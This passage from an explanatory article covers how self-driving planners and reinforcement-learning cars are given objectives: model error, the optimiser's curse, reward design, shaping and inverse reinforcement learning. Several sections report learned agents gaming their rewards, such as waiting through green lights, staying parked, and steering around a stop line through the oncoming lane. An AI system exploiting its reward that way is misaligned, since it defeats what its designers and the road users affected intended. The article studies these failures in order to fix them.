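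Predicting responses also means attributing an objective to every other driver. This planner models them all as caring about keeping their distance, making progress and comfort, with weights that the engineers set. If the modeled drivers are more anxious to avoid a near miss than real ones, the planner will predict that real drivers will give way and will pull out in front of them. Distelzweig and colleagues partly guard against this. Their planner keeps checking whether each driver's observed motion fits the mutual-response prediction or the original one, and it relies less on the mutual-response prediction when that prediction fits worse.

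### Braking on a wet road

The predictions can be wrong even with no one else on the road. Suppose the car approaches a stop line at 10 m/s. In its transition model, full braking slows the car at 7 m/s², but the road is wet and the actual deceleration is only 4 m/s². A car braking from speed v with deceleration a stops in v²/(2a) metres, which is 7.1 metres on the dry road and 12.5 on the wet one. If it starts braking d metres before the line and can't stop in time, it crosses the line at a speed of √(v² − 2ad).

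| Braking starts | Dry road (as the model assumes) | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m before the line | Stops with 5.4 m to spare | Stops at the line |
| 12 m | Stops with 4.9 m to spare | Crosses at 2.0 m/s |
| 9 m | Stops with 1.9 m to spare | Crosses at 5.3 m/s |
| 7.2 m | Stops with 0.1 m to spare | Crosses at 6.5 m/s |

A plan that starts braking 12 metres before the line nearly stops in time on the wet road, although whoever wrote it may never have thought about rain. It works on any surface that allows a deceleration of at least 4.2 m/s². A planner that minimises delay, subject to stopping before the line, will not choose this plan. Its model predicts that 7.2 metres is enough, so it brakes there and removes the margin that would have absorbed most of the model's error.

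A small error in the model can cause this. If the planner brakes at the last moment its model allows, and the real deceleration a is lower than the assumed deceleration â, the car crosses the line at v√(1 − a/â), where v is its speed before braking. With a 10% overestimate of deceleration, the car crosses at 3 m/s, while an underestimate by the same factor makes it stop 0.7 metres early.

Replanning doesn't help the car here, because by the time it can measure that it is slowing too little, it is already braking as hard as it can. Replanning even makes the car less likely to continue braking after a cautious start. If it began braking at 12 metres, it would calculate at the next round that, according to its model, it could safely release the brake.

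The fault is also hard to see in ordinary driving records. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² looks much the same on wet and dry roads, so the model could predict thousands of gentle stops almost perfectly and still be wrong about hard ones, which are the only kind that matters here. Engineers can look for the fault by comparing predicted and measured deceleration in hard stops only, on wet and dry test tracks. Brakes that respond late give a similar symptom, but that is an error in carrying out the plan. Engineers can also rerun the planner with 4, 5 and 6 m/s² in place of 7. If the braking point moves each time and the predicted margin stays near zero, the planner is using all the stopping room that the model predicts.

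### The optimiser's curse

The braking model was biased, but a search produces over-optimistic plans even from unbiased estimates. Suppose a planner compares 100 trajectories that each have a true cost of 50, and every predicted cost has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5. The predictions are right on average, but the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest predicted cost, which will be around 37.5. In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect and showed that people who choose by estimated value should expect to be disappointed.

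With equally good options and bell-curve errors, the average size of the disappointment depends only on the number of options:

| Options compared | Overrating of the best-looking one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

The expected disappointment from choosing the option with the highest estimate shrinks when the options really differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, their original paper gave 0.22 standard deviations. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a faulty simulation and replaced it with 0.54. At that spacing, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

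If all the options are equally good, picking the one with the luckiest estimate does no harm in itself, since every trajectory has a true cost of 50. It does harm when something else depends on the estimate. Suppose a constraint forbids any trajectory with a collision risk above 0.001, and all 100 candidates have a true risk of 0.002. Some will pass because their risk is underestimated, and the planner can choose only from those. Picking the luckiest estimate also does harm when some estimates are noisier than others, because the options with noisier estimates are more likely to be chosen.

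Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If the true values have mean m and variance τ², and the estimates have error variance σ², the corrected value of an estimate x is

m + (x − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

The noisier the estimate, the further the formula moves it towards the mean. When all options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, this makes the expectations realistic without changing the ranking. When the noise differs, the choice can change. A comment under the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of coins. One box has an exact label of 50. Nine others each hold 45, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels reads 60.

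Whether the correction helps depends on the prior. Suppose the chooser believes boxes hold 45 coins on average. With a prior standard deviation of 5, the formula reduces the 60 to about 49, and the chooser rightly takes the exact box. With a standard deviation of 10, it reduces the 60 only to 54, and the chooser takes the bad one. In practice, somebody has to choose the standard deviation, often with little evidence. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) proposes a separate correction factor for each experiment to make the result less sensitive to the prior.

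The correction also assumes that the errors are noise of a known size. On the wet road, the scores of all the braking plans are wrong in the same direction for the same reason. Pulling them towards a common average doesn't account for the possibility that the road allows only 4 m/s² of braking.

Learned world models suffer from both kinds of error, and longer searches find more of them. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) carried out the plan that the cross-entropy method had reached after each round of search. On a task where an agent must get past a wall, 56% of plans worked after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Nothing in the model's predictions reliably distinguished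 the plans that would fail from those that would work. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on some tasks and lowered success on others.

Their repair uses a second small network to infer from the predicted states which actions would have led from one to the next. If these don't match the planned actions, the plan gets a penalty. This check raised success on the wall task after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and increased planning time by at most 3%. Part of the trouble on that task came from position labels in the training data that didn't match the images, and the check helped even though nobody corrected the labels.

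These plans ran to the end without replanning. When Yin and colleagues let the same model plan up to three times per task, it succeeded on 91% of their wall problems. A benchmark that allows replanning can hide how often a single search goes wrong, which matters in situations like the wet road, where there is no second chance. Executing the plan after each round, as Tian and colleagues did, is easy in a simulator and shows whether more searching makes the results worse.

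### Accurate models and good decisions

Engineers usually train the transition model to predict well and leave the objective to the planner. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the two steps as separate problems:

Training: arg max over θ of Σᵢ log p_θ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ)

Control: arg max over actions of E[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Training picks the model settings θ that make the recorded transitions most probable. The reward r is used only later, when the agent searches for the best action, so training doesn't give more weight to the prediction errors that would reduce reward the most.

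The braking example shows that a model with a lower prediction error can lead to worse decisions. Suppose 90% of stops are on dry roads and 10% on wet ones, and the model must predict a single deceleration for both. Predicting the average, 6.7 m/s², gives a mean squared error of 0.81, while always predicting 4 m/s² gives 8.1. But a planner that brakes as late as possible using the first model starts braking 7.5 metres from the line and crosses it at 6.3 m/s on every wet road, whereas the same planner using the second model never crosses it.

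Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a pole balancing on a cart and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. On data covering the whole range of states, they found no clear relation between how well a model predicted and how much reward the planner earned with it. They also adjusted the last layer of one good cart model to lower the reward without hurting its predictions. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the prediction score improved slightly. This shows only that such models exist, but they can't be distinguished from good ones by ordinary training.

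Later experiments have separated the causes better. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) used a small grid world where an agent fetches a key, opens a door and reaches a goal. Six of the 12 numbers describing the state matter for this task, and the other six are irrelevant. Two models whose total error differed by 1% led to success rates of 97% and 37%, depending on which numbers the errors fell on. Searching deeper made errors in the relevant numbers more damaging, while errors in the others remained harmless. When the task changed so that a colour decided which of two goals was safe, the success rate with a model that was noisy about colour dropped from 97% to 82%.

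A model can have low average error on the relevant numbers and still lead the agent to choose badly. Wang and colleagues trained one model on random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned what picking up the key does, and the agent failed every time. Of seven trained models, the one with the lowest error on the relevant numbers gave the agent a success rate of only 4%. The researchers advise measuring errors at the events the decision depends on, which for the car means hard stops on wet roads.

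The final cost can also weaken the link between a model's accuracy and its success. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) compared three models on reaching distant goals in the two-room task. The least accurate model had a success rate of 80%, against 14% and 26% for the other two. The most accurate model was the one at 26%, but it reached 98% once Singh replaced the final cost, which shows that its predictions were already good enough.

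One remedy is to train the model on the quality of the decisions it leads to. Elmachtoub and Grigas, in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, developed this for linear optimisation problems whose costs have to be predicted. Their loss is the true cost of the action chosen under the prediction, minus the true cost of the best action:

loss(ŷ, y) = C(a*(ŷ), y) − C(a*(y), y),

where ŷ is the prediction, y the truth and a*(·) the action that is best for a given value. This loss is awkward to train on, because it stays flat until a change in the prediction changes the decision and then jumps. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore minimise a smoother convex upper bound.

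The same loss can score the two braking models. Suppose the loss is 100,000 for crossing the line and 1 for each metre of stopping short. The model that predicts 6.7 then has an average loss of about 10,000 and the one that predicts 4 has a loss of about 5, so decision-focused training would select the second. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) go further and train the model and the policy together on a single quantity, a guaranteed lower bound on the expected return.

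This kind of training puts the objective into the transition model. The model predicts 4 m/s² because of the penalty of 100,000, even though that figure is wrong 90% of the time. If another team reuses the model to warn the driver behind, it will underestimate how abruptly the car stops on a dry road. Anyone who changes the penalties must also retrain the model. A model that makes separate predictions for wet and dry roads, with a probability for each, avoids the problem, provided that the sensors can tell the roads apart and the planner uses both predictions.

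### Robust planning

A planner can also describe its uncertainty accurately and allow for it. Worst-case planning takes a range of possible models and picks the plan that does best under the least favourable one. If the range covers decelerations between 4 and 7 m/s², the car starts braking 12.5 metres before the stop line, which is 5.4 metres earlier than it needs to on a dry road. If the range also includes ice at 1 m/s², the car has to start braking 50 metres before every stop line, even in summer. Someone has to decide which conditions to leave out, and so accepts a risk on the passengers' behalf.

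Minimising the expected penalty makes that trade-off explicit. With a penalty of 100,000 for crossing and 1 for each metre of stopping short, braking at 12.5 metres is better than braking at 7.2 once the chance of a wet road exceeds about 1 in 19,000. If the penalty for crossing is only 10, the chance has to exceed 35%. This approach requires a believable penalty and probability of a wet road, while the worst-case planner requires neither.

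Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, combine the two in a driving planner that predicts several ways a scene might develop. The planner scores each candidate trajectory by its cost in the worst of these futures up to a chosen moment, and by its probability-weighted average cost after that. For example, if a trajectory has a cost of 100 when a pedestrian steps out and 0 otherwise, and the probability of the pedestrian stepping out is 0.27, the cost counts as 100 before the chosen moment and 27 after it. The planner treats the two periods differently because the car can't undo its first movements but will have more information by the time it makes the later ones. Choosing a later moment makes the car more cautious, and choosing an earlier one makes it less cautious, without any change to the costs.

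Better models reduce the need for such margins. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes training a model on examples altered to make its predictions as bad as possible, so that it improves where a search would otherwise find errors that make actions look better than they are. However, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if a planner may use any policy, including ones that change over time, any model that doesn't rank policies as reality does will rank some worse policy above a better one, unless it rates all policies equally. The theorem doesn't establish how much worse that policy is, or whether a given search would find it. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out the problem under a relaxed definition.

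## Writing the objective by hand: terms, weights and limits

The planners described so far take the cost of each step as given. An engineer who writes that cost by hand has six jobs, and each relies on the ones before it:

1. List the outcomes that matter, and the people they matter to.
2. Choose a measurable quantity for each outcome.
3. Set the exchange rates between the quantities.
4. Decide which outcomes get a limit that no action may break and which get a penalty.
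5. Fix the time span over which scores add up.
6. Test the result on cases where people already agree about the answer.

Published objectives seldom come about this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by practising, usually in a simulator, and doing more of whatever earns reward. The teams behind eight of the papers described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had written a weighted sum and then changed its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

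### Outcomes and the people they affect

For a driving objective, Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside. Those with a stake include passengers, the company running the car, pedestrians, residents and regulators. The right weights may differ between regions, and even between two uses of the same car. Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the law requires a human agent to be loyal to the person they act for and to avoid conflicts of interest, and that computer science has no counterpart to these duties yet. A ride-hailing company could easily put its own revenue into a car's objective without telling the passenger.

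If an engineer leaves an outcome out of the objective, it has zero weight in the decision. The crossing example leaves out rear-end crashes. Suppose a van is following closely and will hit the car with probability 0.1 if the car stops, 0.01 if it slows and 0 if it continues. When the detector fires and a pedestrian collision has a cost of 100,000, the expected cost is 37 for stopping and 541 for slowing, so the car stops. If the engineer adds a cost of 10,000 for a rear-end crash, the expected cost rises to 1,037 for stopping and 641 for slowing, so the car slows. The decision changes once the cost assigned to a rear-end crash exceeds about 5,600.

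Counting an outcome twice can also change the decision. Suppose the engineer sets the penalty for a rear-end crash at 4,000, including 2,000 for repairing the back of the car. Stopping has a lower score than slowing (437 against 581), so the car stops. A colleague then adds a separate term that penalizes the same repairs by another 2,000. This raises the crash penalty to 6,000. Slowing now has the lower score (601 against 637), so the car slows. Knox and colleagues recommend giving the shared part its own term or removing it from all but one term.

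Sometimes an engineer omits a term because the data can't support it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, that marks stop signs and yield signs with the same kind of line. Yield signs are much more common there, so the researchers didn't penalize driving over these lines without stopping. They then tested the cars in CARLA, a driving simulator that enforces stop signs, and watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, the car had nobody to yield to. In 24%, it yielded but stopped before or after the sign, and in 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had learned from the collision penalty to give way to other vehicles, though not reliably, but they had not been trained to obey stop signs.

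### Measuring each outcome

Measuring progress as the share of the route completed can hide differences that matter to passengers. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. Both average 50%, but a passenger would presumably prefer a cancelled ride to being left halfway.

Compliance with the law is harder to quantify. Violations can lead to fines, time lost to police and courts, and occasionally prison, but none of these accounts for the harm to other people. To measure passengers' experience, the company could ask for a rating after each ride, but self-reports are biased and the question soon becomes a nuisance. Repeat bookings may be better evidence.

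A crude measurement can remove differences that matter. The planner that Distelzweig and colleagues built to predict other drivers' responses scores a trajectory's comfort as either 0 or 1, so once a trajectory has failed on comfort, braking even harder does not change its score on that term.

### Exchange rates and the indifference test

Next, the engineer has to specify how much each outcome is worth relative to the others. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the terms can be added without further weights. Some prices already exist. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Saving one statistical life means reducing many small risks of death by enough, in total, that one fewer death is expected.

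Suppose delay at the crossing is measured in seconds, an hour of travel time is worth $20, and one collision in 20 kills the pedestrian. Counting only deaths, a collision costs $580,000, or about 104 million seconds of delay, roughly a thousand times the 100,000 used so far. With the higher figure, the car stops at every crossing, even when the detector reports no pedestrian.

It would do the same at any penalty above about 147,000, and it would then hit someone on 1 approach in 50,000. With a penalty of 100,000, it slows instead of stopping after a silent reading, and it hits someone on about 1 approach in 17,000. Raising the penalty beyond about 147,000 makes the car no safer, because stopping is already the safest action on the list. To do better, the car needs a safer action, such as approaching more slowly from the start. An engineer who saw the car stopping everywhere might reduce the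 penalty until the driving looked normal. But the penalty may well have been right, and the fault may lie in the list of actions, the detector or the assumed probabilities.

It is possible to check an exchange rate without agreeing on any prices. Knox and colleagues compare three drives: a successful trip, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. They look for the probability of success p at which the objective is indifferent between staying parked and setting out:

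G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total score of a drive. At that point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself comes after half a trip, so

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length.

Suppose that on a 10 km trip, success scores 100, a crash −50 and staying parked 0. If p is the probability of success, driving and staying parked score equally when 100p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 1/3. At that rate there are two crashes for every successful trip, so the car covers 20 km and crashes twice. Under this objective, driving therefore scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 10 km. One of the surveyed reward functions also gives 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision, though it gives −50 if the car runs out of time as well.

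If the engineer wants at least 500,000 km between crashes, p/(1 − p) has to be 49,999.5, and the crash penalty has to be about 5 million. With a penalty of 1,000, the required distance is only 105 km per crash, and with 100,000 it is about 10,000 km. Few people would guess the right penalty, which is a good reason to calculate it.

The answer also depends on trip length. With the original scores and trips of 1 km, the objective allows a crash every kilometre, so a taxi doing short trips could crash ten times as often over the same distance. Awarding points for each kilometre travelled avoids this. If the taxi gains g points per kilometre and loses P points per crash, the objective allows one crash per P/g kilometres on trips of any length.

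### When no action satisfies everything

In a weighted sum, enough of one outcome can make up for any amount of another. An engineer who never wants saved time to make up for a serious risk to a pedestrian can use a hard constraint instead.

Another option is a rulebook, a set of rules with an order of priority, in which each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some rule of higher priority. The order can be partial, so some rules may not be ranked against each other. *Rulebooks*, in the documentation for the ScenicRules driving benchmark, represents the order as a graph with a node for each objective and an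 arrow for each priority. The approach is meant for conflicting demands, which Caltech's *EECI 2020* (2020) traces to vaguely written traffic laws, ethics and local driving culture.

The crossing with the van behind shows how the three forms differ. Suppose the engineer allows a risk of at most 0.001 of hitting the pedestrian and at most 0.05 of being hit by the van. After a detection, the risks are:

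| Action | Hitting the pedestrian | Being hit by the van |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.134 | 0 |
| Slow | 0.0054 | 0.01 |
| Stop | 0.0003 | 0.1 |

Continuing and slowing break the limit for the pedestrian, and stopping breaks the limit for the van. No action meets both.

| Form of the objective | Decision |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, rear-end crash at 10,000 | Slow |
| Weighted sum, rear-end crash at 4,000 | Stop |
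| Both limits as hard constraints | None, so the car needs a fallback |
| Ranked rules, pedestrian limit first | Stop |
| Ranked rules, van limit first | Slow |
| Ranked rules, no ranking between the limits | Slow or stop, with nothing to choose between them |

The weighted sum always selects an action, even when every option is bad, and someone would notice this only by checking how large the lowest total is. The hard constraints show that no option is acceptable, but then leave the car without a decision. The ranked rules pick the least bad action without specifying how much of one harm equals another, as long as someone has decided whose safety comes first.

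Ranked rules with no tolerance can lead to extreme decisions. A car that puts any reduction in the pedestrian's risk above any delay would stop even if the chance of someone stepping out were one in a million. The limit of 0.001 prevents this because smaller risks don't count as violations. With no van behind and a silent detector, slowing and stopping both stay within the limit, so the car follows a lower-ranked rule about delay and slows. But the engineer has still traded off risk against delay by choosing 0.001.

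Designers can also combine limits with weighted terms. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduces BehaviorBench, a set of tests for driving planners. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, its score is a weighted average of alignment with the lane (0.5), keeping to the middle of it (0.3) and comfort (0.2).

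The same researchers built a planner that shows how much can depend on the fallback. It first generates 15 candidate trajectories by fixed rules and gives a score of zero to any that would crash, leave the road or make no progress. If all 15 score zero, it takes the eight most likely actions from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, simulates each for one second, and picks the best. In 1,000 busy scenes with traffic that follows simple driving rules, the rule-based planner alone averaged 24 points out of 100, the learned policy alone 45, and the combination 57. More than half of the combined planner's score therefore depended on the fallback.

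### The time span and the end of a run

Besides the horizon and the discount factor, the engineer has to decide what ends a training run, which affects how heavily a crash is penalized. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give a simulated car up to 100 points for completing its route. A collision deducts 1 point and ends the run, so the car also misses out on every point it has not yet earned. Compared with a perfect drive, a crash at the start loses the car 101 points and a crash with 1% of the route left loses it 2, though a person hit in the second crash is presumably harmed just as much.

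A related problem arose in nuPlan, a simulator in which every run lasts 15 seconds. A car that finished its route early could not add to its score or lose any of it by crashing, and the learned policies drove aggressively. The remedy was to make 60% of the total score a bonus that builds up for as long as the run continues, so that a crash always lowers the score.

### Reward shaping

An untrained agent rarely reaches the destination, so it learns little from a reward given only on arrival. Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, a practice called reward shaping. This goes against the advice of two standard textbooks, which Knox and colleagues summarise as measuring outcomes and letting the agent work out how to achieve them.

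Shaping appeared in 13 of the 19 papers, and arguably in two more. The shaping terms penalised changing lanes, steering away from straight ahead or leaving the centre of the lane, and rewarded overtaking. Each of these can favour the wrong action in some situations. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Jaeger and colleagues saw a stranger result when they retrained an existing driving system called Roach. Its reward function rewards the car at every moment for matching a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. Lights in the simulator stay red for long periods and green for short ones. Some cars learned to wait through the green phase because the light would soon turn red and they would again be rewarded for standing still. Many later stopped doing this but still slowed down when approaching a green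 light.

There is a way to give hints without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number for how promising it looks. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the best policies unchanged. The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Over a whole run the extra rewards are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on, and everything cancels except Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). A car that drives in circles gains nothing, because it has to pay back on the way out whatever it earned on the way in.

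Shaping can favour the wrong behaviour if Φ is not zero when a run ends. Suppose the designer of the 10 km trip sets Φ to 12 points for each kilometre covered. A car that crashes halfway has collected 60 points of shaping by then. If the run stops there, its total is −50 + 60 = 10, and crashing scores higher than staying parked. If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of every run, the car loses the 60 points when it crashes and its total returns to −50. A successful trip likewise gains 120 shaping points and loses them at the destination. The shaping points still arrive early enough to help learning, but they no longer affect the comparison between whole drives.

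Knox and colleagues studied ten of the 19 papers in detail, and eight of those used shaping. None of the eight explained which parts of the reward were hints and which were the real objective, or discussed whether the hints were safe in this sense.

### Eight checks and what they found

The survey applied eight checks to the published reward functions. A function that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the other four is a warning.

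| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for behaviour without a safe method? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Order of preference | Does the reward rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How many crashes does the reward accept? | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's |
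| Loopholes | Does unwanted behaviour earn more reward? | No disastrous case, one milder one |
| Missing outcomes | Does the reward ignore something that matters? | No count |
| Double counting | Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until the agent did well? | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | Does the paper give the reward, discount factor, step length and end of a run? | 9 of 10 left something out |

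Seven of the nine functions wrongly scored setting out for a certain collision above staying parked. The estimate for the teenager multiplies the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37 to allow for alcohol. A car could crash 2,000 times as often as that and still be acceptable under the strictest of the nine functions. Police reports miss many minor bumps that a simulator would count as collisions, but that can hardly explain a factor of 2,000. One of the functions came from a racing game, where real-world safety isn't a fair standard.

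The milder loophole also came from racing, where cars kept to the centre of the track because the reward was higher there, and so missed the fastest line. Knox and colleagues suspect that they saw no disastrous loopholes because designers who work by trial and error notice such behaviour and patch the reward. To test a suspected loophole, the researchers suggest scoring both the observed drive and the same drive with only the unwanted behaviour removed. If the observed drive scores higher, the reward is at fault.

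A newer example comes from the cars trained on the map of Tartu, which were penalized for touching a stop line while its light was red. The line spanned only the lane leading into the junction. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and estimated that in about 16% the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. The other 84% arose because CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car is fully inside the junction, while the training reward penalized only contact with the line.

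Trial and error has drawbacks that are harder to see. The designer adjusts the reward to suit one learning algorithm and one length of training, and nobody knows how an agent would behave if it were trained on that reward with another algorithm or for longer. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the real one, and they may change the real one if watching the agent has taught them something about what they want.

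### Heavy penalties and learners that won't move

One obvious objection to the calculated crash penalty of 5 million is that it could stop a learner from ever practising. Suppose the learner starts out crashing on nine trips out of ten. With 100 points for success and −5 million for a crash, driving scores about −4.5 million on average and staying parked scores 0. The learner correctly concludes that it shouldn't drive, so it never gets the practice it needs to become safe.

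Knox and colleagues reply that the right crash penalty for keeping a learner on the road depends on how well it currently drives. The beginner above keeps driving only if the penalty is below about 11 points. Once it crashes on only 1% of trips, the penalty can be as high as 9,900 before it stops driving. A small fixed penalty that suits early training therefore becomes far too lenient later. They propose writing down the true penalty, starting training with a smaller one and raising it in steps to the true value, after which the learner is optimising the real objective. Starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well would also help.

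They offered this as a direction for research and had not tested it. The objection has experimental support. When Jaeger and colleagues trained with the Roach reward on larger batches of experience, the cars learned to stay still on many routes, which earned high rewards for position and direction. Their score on the test routes fell from 34 to 2. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded their own cars separately for comfort, keeping to the speed limit and keeping clear of others, all of which a stationary car does perfectly. In CARLA this made performance worse because the cars could earn these rewards by staying still. In nuPlan it improved the results, partly because every run there starts with the car already moving at the human driver's recorded speed. That fits the suggestion about good starting points, although this is a different kind of starting point and the penalties were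 not heavy.

The objection applies only to agents that learn by crashing. The planner at the crossing can use a penalty of 100,000, or 104 million, from the start, because it calculates the consequences of a collision without experiencing one. If it then does not move, the engineer has learned something about its predictions or its options.

### Reward functions from 2025 and 2026

The papers on CaRL, the Tartu cars and BehaviorBench all describe their rewards in enough detail to repeat the comparison between crashing and staying parked. Both 2026 papers follow the reward design that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* to train simulated cars for 1.6 billion km in traffic made up of other learners. The table assumes that the crash happens halfway through the trip at 10 m/s and leaves out small terms such as those for lane position.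 The last column gives the distance per crash, in trip lengths, at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward on average.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Trip lengths per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues, CARLA | 49 | 0 | 100 | No minimum |
| Jaeger and colleagues, nuPlan | 49.6 | 60 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Sisask and colleagues, strictest setting | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
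| Distelzweig and colleagues, simple reward | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, detailed reward | −4 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |

Four of the five rewards rank a parked car above one that crashes, compared with two of nine in the earlier survey. The exception is the CARLA reward, which would score a car that crashed halfway through every trip higher than one that never moved. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty at 1 so that training would not penalize a new policy for starting to drive. The nuPlan version ranks the parked car higher only because of the bonus for staying in the run.

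None of the five comes close to a human standard of safety. Trips in these simulators are short. For the Tartu cars, a trip is eight waypoints about five seconds apart, or some 400 metres at 10 m/s. Each waypoint earns 0.25 and a crash at 10 m/s loses 2, so a car that crashes every 400 metres scores no worse than one that stays parked. The crash penalty doesn't increase on longer drives, so with more than 16 waypoints, a car that crashes halfway scores better than a parked one. During training, the researchers also gave many of the simulated drivers a much lower collision penalty because they wanted the traffic to include reckless drivers.

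The designers wrote these rewards for training in simulators and never offered them as a full account of good driving. Each reward scores a trip completed without a crash above both crashing and staying parked, so the order of those two would not matter if a car could learn to drive perfectly. The order does matter for a car that will sometimes fail, and Jaeger and colleagues report that even their final policy still crashes.

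A car trained with a lenient reward may still crash less often than the reward allows. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one network that takes the reward weights as an input, then changed the weights one at a time. Cutting the collision weight to a tenth raised the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 3.7% to 4.9%. Cutting the weight for lane alignment to about a fiftieth had no clear effect on alignment, apparently because the other terms were enough to keep the car aligned. Halving the speed limit in the reward slowed the car by 2.2 m/s, as intended, but also raised the number of uncomfortable manoeuvres per run from 0.6 to 4.8, presumably because the car kept braking to stay under the limit.

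## Inferring the objective from people's behaviour and instructions

Most drivers avoid crashes without having put a number on how bad one would be. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective that would explain people's behaviour. Engineers can also infer an objective from a reward function someone has already written, a passenger's corrections, or a spoken request.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

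People in the same situation don't always act alike, so the method needs a rule that turns costs into probabilities. Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed the usual one in 2008:

P(i) = exp(−w · fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−w · fⱼ)

Here fᵢ lists the features of trajectory i, such as its delay and collision risk, and w holds their weights, so w · fᵢ is the trajectory's cost. The sum runs over all the trajectories the person could have chosen. Every extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely. This distribution has the maximum entropy of all those that match the average features of the recorded trajectories, meaning that it is otherwise as random as possible.

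Suppose an engineer records human drivers who reach the crossing with the same belief as the car, 0.27. Of these drivers, 73% slow and 27% stop. Those odds are about 2.7 to 1, so stopping must cost the drivers one unit more than slowing. Stopping adds 6 units of delay and lowers the collision probability by 0.0051, so the collision cost C has to satisfy

6 − 0.0051 × C = 1,

which gives C ≈ 980. A car with this penalty would slow.

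When there are many weights, a program has to find them step by step. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) compares the average features of the recorded trajectories with the averages predicted under the current weights, then changes the weights to close the gap. At the crossing, a first guess of 100 for the collision penalty gives a predicted average collision probability of 0.0054. The drivers accepted only 0.0040, so the program raises the penalty to 980, where the two probabilities match.

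### Why behaviour fits many objectives

The calculation assumed that the weights on delay were known. If the engineer has to infer them too, many combinations of weights fit the 73%. Even drivers who don't care about collisions at all would fit it if they weighted each unit of delay only a sixth as heavily. The engineer could identify these drivers by also recording a third option, carrying on without slowing. They would choose it on 59% of approaches, while drivers with a collision penalty of 980 would practically never choose it.

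Observing people in enough different situations can remove this kind of ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes another kind, caused by people's mistakes, that such observation can't remove. Suppose the drivers think pedestrians are ten times less likely to step out than they really are. The same 73% then implies a penalty of 9,800, and a car that combined this penalty with the correct belief would stop. At every crossing, these drivers behave exactly like drivers with the correct belief and a tenth of the penalty, because their choices depend only on the probability multiplied by the penalty.

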